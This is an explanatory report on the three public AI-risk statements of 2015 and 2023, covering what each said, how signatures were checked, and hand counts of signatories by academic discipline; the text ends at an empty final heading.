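# What the Signatories of Public AI Risk Statements Show About Scientists' Beliefs, by Discipline

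## What did the three statements say, and why are their signatures used as evidence?

Three public statements about artificial intelligence have drawn more than 43,000 signatures in total. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (the 2015 letter), an open letter recommending research. In March 2023, the same nonprofit published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter), which asked companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), a single sentence about human extinction.

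The signatories of the three statements include many of the best-known researchers in machine learning, the field on which nearly all current AI is based, as well as cosmologists, geneticists, economists and philosophers. Campaigners often cite the lists of names as evidence that scientists in general take the danger seriously. Whether the signatures support that claim depends first on what the statements said, and the three differ more than their shared reputation suggests.

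### The 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014. Its co-founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Fortune, 2023). In its *AI FAQ* (2015), the institute credited the 2015 letter to its founders and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, working with other AI researchers, some of whom also signed.

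The institute's page now dates the letter 28 October 2015, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, had already posted the text on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 signatories at that point and described them as AI scientists and AI safety researchers. In December, AI Magazine printed the text as Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues' *Letter to the Editor* (2015), signed by ten people, all of them AI researchers or founders of AI companies. The letter therefore began within the field, and most people from other disciplines signed later. The counter on the institute's page shows 11,251 signatures, though a sentence further down still gives "over 8,000".

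Most of the letter is optimistic. It describes progress in speech recognition, translation and driverless cars, notes that money was flowing into research, and looks forward to benefits that might extend to ending disease and poverty. It mentions "avoiding potential pitfalls" once but doesn't name any. The words "risk", "danger" and "extinction" do not appear, and the closest it comes to a warning is the statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, which they called "both important and timely".

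Attached to the letter was a longer document with examples of such research, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). According to the letter, the research spans economics, law and philosophy as well as computer security and AI itself. An economist or philosopher who signed was therefore supporting, among other things, more work in their own field, which they could do without any particular fear of AI.

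The Future of Life Institute wrote in the FAQ that nobody yet knew whether AI would turn out like the internet, with great benefits and fairly small risks, or more like nuclear technology. The institute also called research into superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) an important part of the letter, but the word does not appear in the letter, so someone who read only the letter before signing would not have come across the idea there.

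### The pause letter

The institute's pause letter came eight years later and had a different tone. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. By 29 March, when Fortune reported on it, over 1,100 people had signed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Russell, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else first heard of the letter when they were asked to sign it.

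The letter describes a problem and makes a demand. It begins by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The footnote to that claim cites works on different kinds of risk, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which concerns machines that escape human control, a paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the harms of large language models, and a study of which jobs such models might affect. The letter then accuses AI companies of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody can understand or reliably control.

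The letter then lists four questions about whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. Signing a list of questions commits a person to rather little. A political scientist who worried about propaganda but thought the question about nonhuman minds silly could still sign in good conscience. The word "extinction" does not appear in this letter either.

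The demand is much more definite. The letter calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and if the laboratories do not agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety rules, with outside audits. The letter also proposes seven longer-term measures, including new regulators, watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It states that it is not calling for a halt to AI development in general.

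The institute hoped that companies would use the pause to coordinate, and that the letter would "help channel the political will" for regulation. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave the key message as "Our societies need time to adapt". The newsletter lists harms from bias, disinformation, autonomous weapons, theft of intellectual property, and damage to labour markets and the environment, but does not list human extinction. By the institute's own account, then, someone could want the pause for reasons unrelated to extinction.

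The pause letter's page shows a count of 31,810 signatures. Pranksters added some false names in the first week. The Future of Life Institute's descriptions give only a rough idea of who signed. At the end of March 2023, the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, but it didn't say what the professors taught. Six months later, its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) described the more than 30,000 signatories as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders", although the letter's page invites any visitor to sign.

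### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. The full text is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* names the Center as the writer. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, has told Canadian members of parliament that he initiated the statement, which is consistent with the Center having written it.

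The sentence is a judgement about priorities and makes few factual claims. A signatory has to think that AI carries some risk of extinction and that people can do something about it. The sentence doesn't specify how large the risk is, when or how extinction might happen, or what anyone should do. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sign without inconsistency, because with eight billion people alive, that chance means eight million expected deaths, and most governments would treat a threat of that size as a priority. Someone who puts the chance at one in two can also sign, and the list doesn't distinguish between the two.

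The Center for AI Safety's statement puts AI in the same class of priorities as nuclear war. It does not say that the two dangers are equally large or likely, and a signatory might well think they are not. Readers have often read more into the statement, and the Center encouraged them with the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which describes the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

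The Center deliberately kept the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told the New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The Center said it aimed to open up discussion and "to create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

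In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten professors in a department might each worry about AI but keep quiet because they assume the other nine would laugh, and each would take the others' silence as confirmation. A list with all ten names on it wouldn't change anyone's opinion of AI, but it would show each of them that it is safe to talk. Hendrycks thought the field was in something like this state, with many people expressing concern in private while even insiders believed there were only a handful of "doomers". Krueger similarly told the parliamentarians that for most of his career the subject was taboo and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it.

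A list of names is a sensible way to break a silence. The names need to be eminent and reasonably numerous, but they don't need to be representative, as they would if the list were used as a measurement. The Center for AI Safety later wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #65* that its statement was "intended to establish a consensus about risks from AI", whereas the pause letter called for a specific policy. "Establish" can mean to bring something about or to prove that it exists. A list of willing signatories can bring a consensus about, but proving that one exists requires knowing something about the people who are missing from the list.

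Over 350 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* when it launched, according to Roose. The Center publishes no running total, but an October 2024 copy of the page shows about 690 names, followed by a button for more.

### What a signatory endorsed

The table compares the three statements on the main propositions. "Implied" means that signing would make little sense for someone who rejected the proposition.

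| Proposition | 2015 letter | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could bring great benefits | Yes | Yes | No mention |
| Research on making AI safe or beneficial deserves more effort | Yes | Yes | No mention |
| AI can pose serious risks to society | Only "potential pitfalls" | Yes | Implied |
| Laboratories should pause the largest training runs | No mention | Yes | No mention |
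| There is some risk that AI causes human extinction | No mention | Raised only as questions about replacement and loss of control | Implied |
| Reducing that risk should be a global priority | No mention | No mention | Yes |
| The chance of extinction exceeds some given figure | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Adding the three totals would therefore give a number with no clear meaning. The longest list is for a policy demand that people could have signed for several reasons, and the second longest is for a call for research that hardly anyone would oppose. Only the statement with the shortest list directly concerns extinction risk, and even for that statement the last row of the table is empty.

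### Why people count the names anyway

Economists and psychologists distinguish between stated beliefs, which people report, and revealed beliefs, which others infer from what people do. If a man says the milk is still good, but then sniffs the carton and drinks his coffee black, an onlooker might infer that he thinks the milk has gone bad. That inference can be wrong, since he may just like black coffee.

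A signature counts as revealed evidence, even though it endorses a written statement. The drafters choose the wording, and signatories can only accept or reject it. Survey researchers choose whom to approach, ask them all the same question, and record the answers of those who disagree or don't know. But the host of an open letter hears only from people who agree, or agree enough to sign.

Even so, the signatures are often cited as evidence. In his testimony, Krueger cited the "hundreds of other AI researchers" who had joined Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, in signing the extinction statement. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, introduces the worry by citing both 2023 texts. In a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the launch announcement on the forum LessWrong, one signatory reported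 showing a slide of selected names in nearly every talk to charities, business leaders or officials. The Center for AI Safety has similarly treated the breadth of signatories to a later statement on superintelligence as a sign that opinions were changing.

Signatures are also used because there is little other evidence of what scientists outside machine learning believe, meaning those whose main field is neither AI nor the computer science close to it. The large surveys of expert opinion on AI risk have mostly gone to people who publish at machine-learning conferences, so they generally don't reach virologists or climate scientists. These scientists can still sign open letters, and the extinction statement lists a position beside almost every name, so readers can identify signatories such as a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, a Yale astrophysicist and a climate scientist from Rutgers.

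Signatories from outside AI interest both sides of the argument. Some of the extinction statement's most prominent signatories run companies that build AI, so a sceptic may suspect them of advertising its power. A biologist doesn't have that commercial motive. But she may also know no more about how AI systems work than any other well-read person, in which case her signature is some evidence of how far the concern has spread but only weak evidence of whether it is justified.

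A commenter under the LessWrong announcement doubted that the signatories all had the same danger in mind, and proposed sending each of them a list of specific risks to rate by probability. That would have produced survey data, though only from people who had already signed. The Center instead described its coalition by field. Alongside the AI experts, its press release lists philosophers, ethicists, legal scholars, economists, physicists, political scientists, and scientists who study pandemics, nuclear technology and the climate, but it does not give the number in each group.

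## How are the names checked and sorted by discipline?

Counting the scientists in each discipline requires confirming that the people listed really signed and deciding which discipline each person belongs to. The hosts of the three statements checked the signatures, with mixed success, and left most of the sorting to whoever uses the names.

### Did these people really sign?

Anyone who signs the extinction statement must give an email address and answer a verification message before their name can appear. A person who helped process the signatures at the launch said that the organisers verified work addresses and looked further into possible impostors. They also published only names they considered impressive enough, because they thought this would give the statement more authority. The published list therefore probably leaves out some people who signed. A postdoctoral ecologist could have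 confirmed her email and still not appeared, so the list is a poor guide to opinion among junior scientists.

An email check links a name to an inbox but shows little about the person's job. Signatories on the Center for AI Safety's list seem to have typed in their own titles. One is listed as a "Memeber of Technical Staff", another as working at the "Institut Polytechnique de Oaris", and the head of TED as its "Dreamer-in-Chief". Sorting these names by discipline therefore relies on self-descriptions, which are usually honest but often incomplete.

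The Future of Life Institute checks signatures at two levels. Every published signature passes an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by the institute's vetting team. The institute calls a signature "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the signatory, or if the signatory has said publicly online that they signed. This explanation appears with the 2015 letter's list of signatories, and the institute uses the same wording for other letters. It is undated, so it may describe current practice better than practice in 2015.

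The pause letter ran into trouble before its official release. The institute had put the text under embargo, but someone shared it early on social media and pranksters added names. The journalist Brandon Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates both appeared near the top. Altman would have been asking his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then came back after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's joined it. (Altman and Gates did later sign the extinction statement.)

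The list also included Xi Jinping, whose entry misspelled the name of his country, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which summarised Guardian reporting.

The Future of Life Institute responded by holding back new names until its vetting caught up. It wrote in its FAQ that some people had been "incorrectly and maliciously added", and that everyone at the top of the list was now genuine. That assurance is plausible because the institute knew many of these people had signed. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report that the institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. The institute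 did not say the rest of the list was genuine, but the letter's page gives an address for reporting signatures added in error.

False names probably have little effect on a count by discipline. Pranksters choose famous people, and famous people complain. Few people would bother to forge a little-known scientist's signature, although such a forgery might well stay on the list for years.

### How many people signed the pause letter?

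On 31 March 2023, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures on the letter, while the Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported over 30,000. Both figures can be right, since the institute had stopped displaying new names. Presumably Reuters used the number on display and the institute used the number it had received. The FAQ from the same day fits this explanation, because the 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors it mentions already add up to far more than the Reuters total.

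Another discrepancy, in the number of signatures, is harder to explain. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had gathered over 50,000 in less than two months. But the Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, from September 2023, gives "30,000+", and Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) gives more than 30,000. The counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810 in August 2026.

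The most likely explanation is that the institute received 50,000 submissions and 31,810 passed vetting. If so, it discarded more than 18,000 entries, over a third of the total, presumably because they were duplicates, jokes or unconfirmed addresses. This is a guess, because the institute has given no breakdown, and the larger figure could be a mistake. The lower figure is the better one to use because the institute publishes it beside the names.

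### How researchers sorted three letters in mathematics

A dispute among mathematicians offers a good model for sorting the names. In December 2019, a vice president of the American Mathematical Society published an essay against diversity statements, which applicants for academic jobs write to describe how they would support inclusion. Three public letters followed, one defending the statements, one calling for open debate, and one opposing the statements.

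In *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity*, Topaz, Cart and colleagues (2020) examined who had signed each letter. They first deleted duplicate and joke signatures, such as "Donald J. Trump, University of Washington, D.C." They also excluded six people who had signed both the letter defending the statements and the letter calling for debate. That left 1,425 signatories.

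Six of the ten researchers had themselves helped to draft one of the letters and signed it, so there was a good case for giving the sorting to strangers. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to research every signatory. For people in higher education, the workers recorded three things:

- **Field:** mathematics, statistics or data science, mathematics education, computing, or other, judged from the person's department, degree programme or title.
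- **Role:** from undergraduate to retired professor.
- **Institution:** one of two classes of American research university, another American institution, or one abroad.

Four workers independently looked up each person, and the researchers accepted an answer if at least three agreed. If not, they posted the record once more and required three out of five to agree. Otherwise, they recorded the answer as missing. Workers could also choose "cannot confidently determine" instead of guessing.

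Some of the researchers then checked a random 72 records themselves. They found four errors in role and none in field or institution. Finding none in 72 records is still compatible with a true error rate of about 4 per cent. When the researchers merged the roles into two groups, people with secure jobs and people without, only one of the four errors still put someone in the wrong group. Counts of the AI statements' signatories should likewise be more reliable in broad groups than in narrow ones, because it is easier to establish that someone is a life scientist than to decide between biophysics and neuroscience.

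Topaz and colleagues warn that the signatories they studied "do not represent a random sample" of mathematicians or of any other group. Their statistical tests compare the letters' signatories only with each other. For example, people in mathematics education made up 6 per cent of the academics who signed only the letter defending diversity statements, more than one would expect if field made no difference to which letter people signed. Even accurate sorting can't show whether this reflects the values of people in that field or the way news of the letter travelled through their professional networks.

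### A rule for the AI statements

Most of the signatories in the mathematics study worked in one discipline or close to it. The AI statements drew people from across the university, and the hardest line to draw is the one around machine learning itself. A workable rule has four parts:

1. Go by the person's main appointment, and take the first academic one if there are several. Someone with a physics degree who runs a company counts as an executive.
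2. Treat AI, machine learning and robotics as inside the boundary, together with the rest of computer science and electrical engineering. The title "Professor of Computer Science" doesn't reveal how close a person's work is to machine learning.
3. Treat natural, medical and social scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and other engineers as scientists outside machine learning. Count philosophers, lawyers and historians separately, since few people mean them when they say "scientists".
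4. If a title names no field, record the person as unknown. Look up all such people or none of them.

The last part is there because of people like Peter Singer, who appears on the extinction statement only as "Professor, Princeton University". Most people sorting the names would know that Singer is a philosopher and fill in his field from memory. They would do the same for Joshua Greene, a psychologist listed as "Professor, Harvard University", and for the philosopher Huw Price. They wouldn't recognise an obscure professor in Girona or Siena, so the count would favour disciplines whose members are famous.

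The Center for AI Safety gives nearly every name on the extinction statement one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", but neither is a discipline. Other Notable Figures include the musician Grimes, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Google Cloud's head of AI research. They also include nine people whose printed titles contain the words "computer science", among them Norman Sadeh, Stefan Tai, Clayton Lewis and Mehran Sahami, who chaired Stanford's computer science department. A director of marketing science at Meta is listed under AI Scientists.

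The Center's labels help classify engineers. Philip Torr's title, Professor of Engineering Science at Oxford, would put him outside machine learning, but he works on computer vision and the Center labels him an AI Scientist. The classification is less clear for mathematicians and physicists, because someone with that label may have trained and made a career in another field and only recently become interested in AI.

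It therefore makes sense to count twice. A strict count follows the four-part rule and also keeps everyone labelled an AI Scientist inside the boundary. A loose count places computer scientists and electrical engineers outside it unless they carry that label, and natural scientists, social scientists and mathematicians outside it whatever their label. The loose count also requires looking up anyone whose title doesn't settle the matter. The table applies both counts to some hard cases and, for comparison, one easy case.

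| Signatory | Printed title | Label | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Professor, MIT, Center for AI and Fundamental Interactions | AI Scientists | Inside | Outside (physics) |
| Lionel Levine | Associate Professor of Mathematics, Cornell | AI Scientists | Inside | Outside (mathematics) |
| Philip Torr | Professor of Engineering Science, Oxford | AI Scientists | Inside | Inside |
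| James Mickens | Professor of Computer Science, Harvard | Other Notable Figures | Inside | Outside (computing) |
| Yannis Tsividis | Professor of Electrical Engineering, Columbia | None | Inside | Outside (electrical engineering) |
| Joshua Greene | Professor, Harvard | Other Notable Figures | Unknown | Outside (psychology) |
| Stephen Luby | Professor of Medicine (Infectious Diseases), Stanford | Other Notable Figures | Outside (medicine) | Outside (medicine) |

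The choice makes a large difference among the first hundred names on the extinction statement. The strict count gives five scientists outside machine learning: Robock, Luby, the genomics researcher David Haussler, the nuclear engineer Ju Li and the astronomer Martin Rees. The loose count adds at least five more: Mickens, Tegmark, the cryptographer Martin Hellman, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Including the three philosophers whose titles name their subject brings the total to at least thirteen. Even the strict count is debatable, since Haussler did well-known work on the theory of machine learning before turning to genomes.

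Further down the list, missing information is a bigger problem than the boundary between disciplines. More than fifty of the Other Notable Figures have an academic title that names no field. Many of them would turn out to be scientists outside machine learning if someone looked them up. For instance, William Ripple of Oregon State University is an ecologist, and Roberto Battiston of the University of Trento is a physicist. A count of such scientists from printed titles alone will therefore be too low, and it will miss the most people in fields whose members tend to write only "Professor" and their university.

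## How many scientists outside machine learning signed, and from which fields?

At least 90 scientists outside machine learning have signed the extinction statement, making up 13 per cent of the 689 names on an October 2024 copy of the list. About three quarters of these scientists work in biology, medicine, physics, astronomy or the social sciences. The pause letter probably has several hundred such signatories among its more than 30,000. Ten of the 112 earliest signatories of the 2015 letter are scientists outside machine learning, but the full number is the hardest to judge because those 112 are only 1 per cent of the total.

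The organisations behind the statements have not published numbers by discipline, so all of these figures were counted by hand from the titles printed beside the signatories' names. They use the strict version of the sorting rule, which treats all of computing and electrical engineering as part of machine learning.

### The extinction statement

The totals below sort the people on the Center for AI Safety's list by the first field mentioned in their titles, either directly or through a department, school or institute devoted to it. A professor at Harvard Medical School goes under medicine, while someone listed only as a professor at Harvard University goes under "no field given".

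| Group | Signatories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 23 | Kevin Esvelt (biology, MIT), Vernon Louw (clinical haematology, Cape Town) |
| Physics and astronomy | 18 | Martin Rees (Cambridge), Priyamvada Natarajan (Yale) |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 10 | James Pennebaker (Texas), Dean Mobbs (Caltech) |
| Mathematics and statistics | 7 | Jacob Tsimerman (Toronto), Olle Häggström (Chalmers) |
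| Economics | 7 | Anton Korinek (Virginia), Jason Abaluck (Yale) |
| Other social science | 20 | Margaret Levi (political science, Stanford), Hugh Gusterson (anthropology, British Columbia) |
| Engineering outside computing | 3 | Ju Li (nuclear and materials science, MIT) |
| Earth and climate science | 1 | Alan Robock (Rutgers) |
| Chemistry | 1 | Mamuka Matsaberidze (Georgian Technical University) |
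| All scientists outside machine learning | 90 | |
| Philosophy | 23 | David Chalmers (New York), Hilary Greaves (Oxford) |
| Law | 8 | Martha Minow (Harvard) |
| Other humanities and arts | 7 | John Jeffries Martin (history, Duke) |
| Academic post, no field given | 74 | Avi Loeb (Harvard), Peter Singer (Princeton) |
| Labelled "AI Scientists" | 310 | Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto) |
| Others in computing or electrical engineering | 22 | Martin Hellman (Stanford) |
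| Everyone else | 155 | Bill Gates, Grimes |
| All names | 689 | |

Nearly half the signatories work in AI or elsewhere in computing. "Everyone else" consists mostly of executives, officials, campaigners, policy staff and writers, but it also includes a few scientists listed under non-scientific titles. Allison Macfarlane, a geologist, is counted as an official because she signed as a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist, but his printed title is executive director of the Future of Life Institute.

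The 23 biologists and doctors are a varied group. Ten have titles in clinical medicine, including three in psychiatry or neurology and a hospital consultant in palliative care. Nine are biologists, three are epidemiologists and one teaches health and exercise science in New Jersey. Only four of the titles mention infectious disease or epidemiology, so this is not mainly a group of pandemic experts. Most of the 23 work on something with no obvious link to AI or extinction.

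The physicists show why the names need reading one by one. A search of the page for the word "physics" would pick up Alakh Pandey, who founded an Indian tutoring company called Physics Wallah, and it would miss the astrophysicist Avi Loeb, whose title at Harvard is Professor of Science. At least seven more physicists sit among the academics with no field given:

- Álvaro De Rújula and Ivan Gnesi, both researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory
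- Roberto Battiston
- Martin Cederwall
- Goetz Neuneck
- Ken Olum
- Trevor Ponman

Including these eight would raise the number of physicists and astronomers from 18 to 26. Adding the theoretical chemists Luca Frediani and Ramon Carbó-Dorca would raise the number of chemists from one to at least three. The table leaves all of them under "no field given", as the sorting rule requires.

Philosophy is the best-represented discipline outside computing. Twenty-five titles mention it, but two put another field first. Mitchell Berman is a professor of law and philosophy, so he goes under law. Jeff Sebo's first appointment is in environmental studies, so he goes under other social science, although most people who know his work would call him a philosopher. Singer, Huw Price, William MacAskill and Toby Ord are also missing from the philosophy row, because their titles give only a rank and a university.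 Counting philosophers as scientists would raise the total from 90 to at least 113.

The Center for AI Safety's press release named climate scientists and nuclear scientists among the groups in its coalition. But only one signatory, Robock, has a title in climate science, and only one, Li, has a title in nuclear science.

#### How far off could the total be?

The largest source of error is the 74 academics with no field given. The total would stay at 90 if none of them were scientists outside machine learning, and rise to 164, or 24 per cent of the list, if all of them were. Neither extreme is realistic, since the 74 include all the physicists just mentioned, as well as several philosophers, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the roboticist Cosimo Della Santina.

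A better guess comes from the academics whose field is clear. Excluding everyone labelled an AI Scientist, there are 150 of them, of whom 90 (60 per cent) are scientists outside machine learning, 38 are in law, the humanities and the arts, and 22 are in computing or electrical engineering. If the same proportion held among the 74 whose field is unclear, scientists outside machine learning would gain about 44, bringing their total to roughly 134, or 19 per cent of the list. This assumes that physicists and philosophers are equally likely to leave their field off a form, which may not be true, but the estimate is unlikely to be far wrong.

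The choice of where machine learning ends affects the total about as much. The loose count adds the 22 people in computing and electrical engineering, Max Tegmark, and five people labelled AI Scientists whose titles are in mathematics or statistics. This raises the total from 90 to about 118, before anyone looks up the 74.

Smaller judgement calls probably matter less. Eric Alm of MIT directs a centre for microbiome research and is a professor of biological engineering, so he could count as a biologist or an engineer. Tulio de Oliveira, a professor of data science and bioinformatics in South Africa, could arguably go under computing instead of biology. Samuel Perez calls himself an economist but works at a pre-university college in Canada. Someone else sorting the same list would probably add a few names, remove a few others, and reach a total within ten of this one.

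The October 2024 page ends with a "Show More" button that may have led to more names, and people have had two years to sign since then. All the percentages above describe the 689 visible names and might not hold for the whole list. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's page from January 2026 shows only 50 names. Robock is the only one of them who counts as a scientist outside machine learning under the strict rule, so a visitor who reads only the first screen sees almost none of these scientists.

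### The 2015 letter

A note by an editor of AI Magazine is the closest thing to a published breakdown of who signed the 2015 letter. The magazine printed the letter, by Russell and colleagues, in its winter 2015 issue, and by then nearly 7,000 people had signed. The note lists twenty ways the signatories described themselves, from computer scientists, entrepreneurs and chief executives to artists, futurists and filmmakers, and adds that members of many other fields also signed.

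The note shows that people well outside AI had signed the letter by the end of its first year, but it is of little use for counting them because it gives no numbers and mixes disciplines with occupations. A professor of physics could appear under "professors" or "physicists", and an economics student under "students" or "economists". Apart from engineers and health-care professionals, the only scientists it lists from outside computing are statisticians, economists and physicists. It does not list biologists or chemists, though at least one prominent geneticist, George Church, had signed.

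The magazine also printed the earliest signatories in the order they signed. The ten AI researchers and founders at the head of the letter are the start of this list, which has 112 names. The great majority work in AI, elsewhere in computing, or in organisations concerned with AI safety. Under the strict rule, ten are scientists outside machine learning:

- **Physics and astronomy:** Stephen Hawking, Martin Rees, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Frank Wilczek and Marin Soljačić
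- **Psychology and cognitive science:** Joshua Greene and Margaret Boden
- **Statistics:** Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student at Harvard
- **Economics:** Erik Brynjolfsson, who directed an MIT initiative on the digital economy

Including Church would bring the count to eleven, but his entry lists only "Harvard & MIT". Counting Krakovna as a scientist outside machine learning is generous, since she later made her career in AI safety at DeepMind, and Boden spent much of her career writing about AI.

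Most of the ten already had a link to the organisations promoting the letter. Tegmark, Aguirre and Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Rees was a founder of CSER, the Cambridge centre that posted the letter in January 2015, and CSER's announcement describes Hawking and Boden as its advisers. Of the remaining four, Wilczek and Soljačić were professors in Tegmark's department. Because the early names reflect whom the organisers knew, they are a poor guide to how physicists or psychologists in general received the letter.

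The result also depends on which version of the early list one reads. The web page for Russell and colleagues' letter shows 86 prominent signatories. The first 85 match the start of the magazine's list, and the last is Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The web page stops before the part of the magazine's list that includes Greene, Krakovna, Tegmark, Aguirre, Wilczek and Soljačić, so it shows only two of the magazine's six physicists.

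Ten out of 112 is about 9 per cent, but there is no good reason to think that share holds for all 11,251 signatories, which would mean roughly 1,000 people. The organisers knew many of the early signatories personally, whereas later ones found the letter through the press or friends, and many of those were students, developers and other people who are not scientists by profession. Anyone who wants to sort the rest could start with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016), but sorting over 11,000 names would need something like the paid coders that the mathematics study used.

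### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, which hosted the pause letter, reported that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed it by the end of March 2023. The institute had received some 30,000 signatures by then, so chief executives made up about 6 per cent of the total and professors about 5 per cent.

The institute didn't give the professors' fields or explain who counts as a professor. In the early list, people with "professor" in their title include assistant, adjunct, visiting and retired professors. The 1,500 would not include scientists without the title, such as postdoctoral researchers and the staff of research institutes.

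#### What the early names show

The Future of Life Institute's page links to the full list. The early names are also in copies that other people made in the first days. The longest copy, posted to an online discussion group, reproduces the institute's letter with well over 1,000 names. Most entries give a job title, and many include prizes and fellowships, which often help to identify a person's field.

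That copy contains errors. For example, it lists the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and the bioinformatician Yves Moreau twice each, and it describes Elias Sundqvist as a retired senator with a doctorate from Stanford, in exactly the words it uses for former US senator Timothy Wirth. The order of the names is a more serious problem, because any count that stops partway down will overstate the share of professors. Famous people come first, followed by a long run of professors and company founders, then engineers and doctoral students, and finally hundreds of people with no title or with descriptions such as pilot, electrician and mother.

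The top of the list is the safest part to use because it can be checked against a second copy. That copy, in Machine Learning Times' *Breaking News*, a newsletter post from the letter's first days, contains about 230 names, and the same people appear in the longer copy with the same titles. Thirty-nine of them, or 17 per cent, are scientists outside machine learning under the strict rule. The table compares them with the counts for the other two statements.

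| Field | Extinction statement (689 names) | 2015 letter (first 112) | Pause letter (about 230 early names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | 18 | 6 | 17 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Biology and medicine | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Earth and climate science | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Engineering outside computing | 3 | 0 | 4 |
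| Economics | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Other social science | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| All scientists outside machine learning | 90 | 10 | 39 |
| Philosophy | 23 | 2 | 5 |
| Law | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The physicists who signed early include Pablo Jarillo-Herrero of MIT, who won the Wolf Prize, and John Wettlaufer of Yale, whose entry mentions the Nobel Committee for Physics. The chemist is Richard Compton of Oxford. John Hopfield of Princeton is hard to classify. His entry describes him as the inventor of associative neural networks, which puts him inside machine learning, but he trained as a physicist and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work.

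At least a dozen more physicists and astronomers appear further down the longer copy, including Debra Fischer of Yale and Gordon Kane of Michigan. That part of the list also includes John Tsang of Yale (immunology), David Balding of Melbourne (statistical genomics), Antonio Rangel of Caltech (neuroscience and economics), and Peter Jaffé of Princeton (civil engineering). These names show that scientists from many disciplines signed in the first week, but this part of the list is too disordered for a reliable full count.

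Press coverage at the time tended to hide this variety. In *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, the trade site EMSNow reprinted the first 28 names and introduced them as "technologist signatories", although they included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang, the head of a Harvard ethics centre and two physics professors.

#### A rough estimate for the professors

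A rough estimate from the early names is that about 370 of the 1,500 professors were scientists outside machine learning. About 160 of the 230 people hold an academic post, and 39 of those, or about a quarter, have a title in a science outside machine learning. The estimate applies that share to the 1,500 professors.

That figure counts none of the nearly 60 people with unclear titles as scientists outside machine learning. If all of them were, the proportion would rise to 60 per cent and the estimate to 900. The true number is probably between the two estimates, since the unclear group includes AI researchers such as Andrew Barto and David Krueger as well as people like the psychologist Greene.

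All of this assumes that the academics who signed early resemble those who signed later. The early group may well include a larger share of AI researchers, because the institute had approached many of them before publication. In that case, the share from other sciences would be higher among later signatories. But even 900 scientists from other fields would be about 3 per cent of the 30,000 people who had signed by the end of March. It would be wrong to describe those 30,000 people as scientists, though it is fair to say that hundreds of scientists from other fields signed the pause letter.

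### People who signed more than one statement

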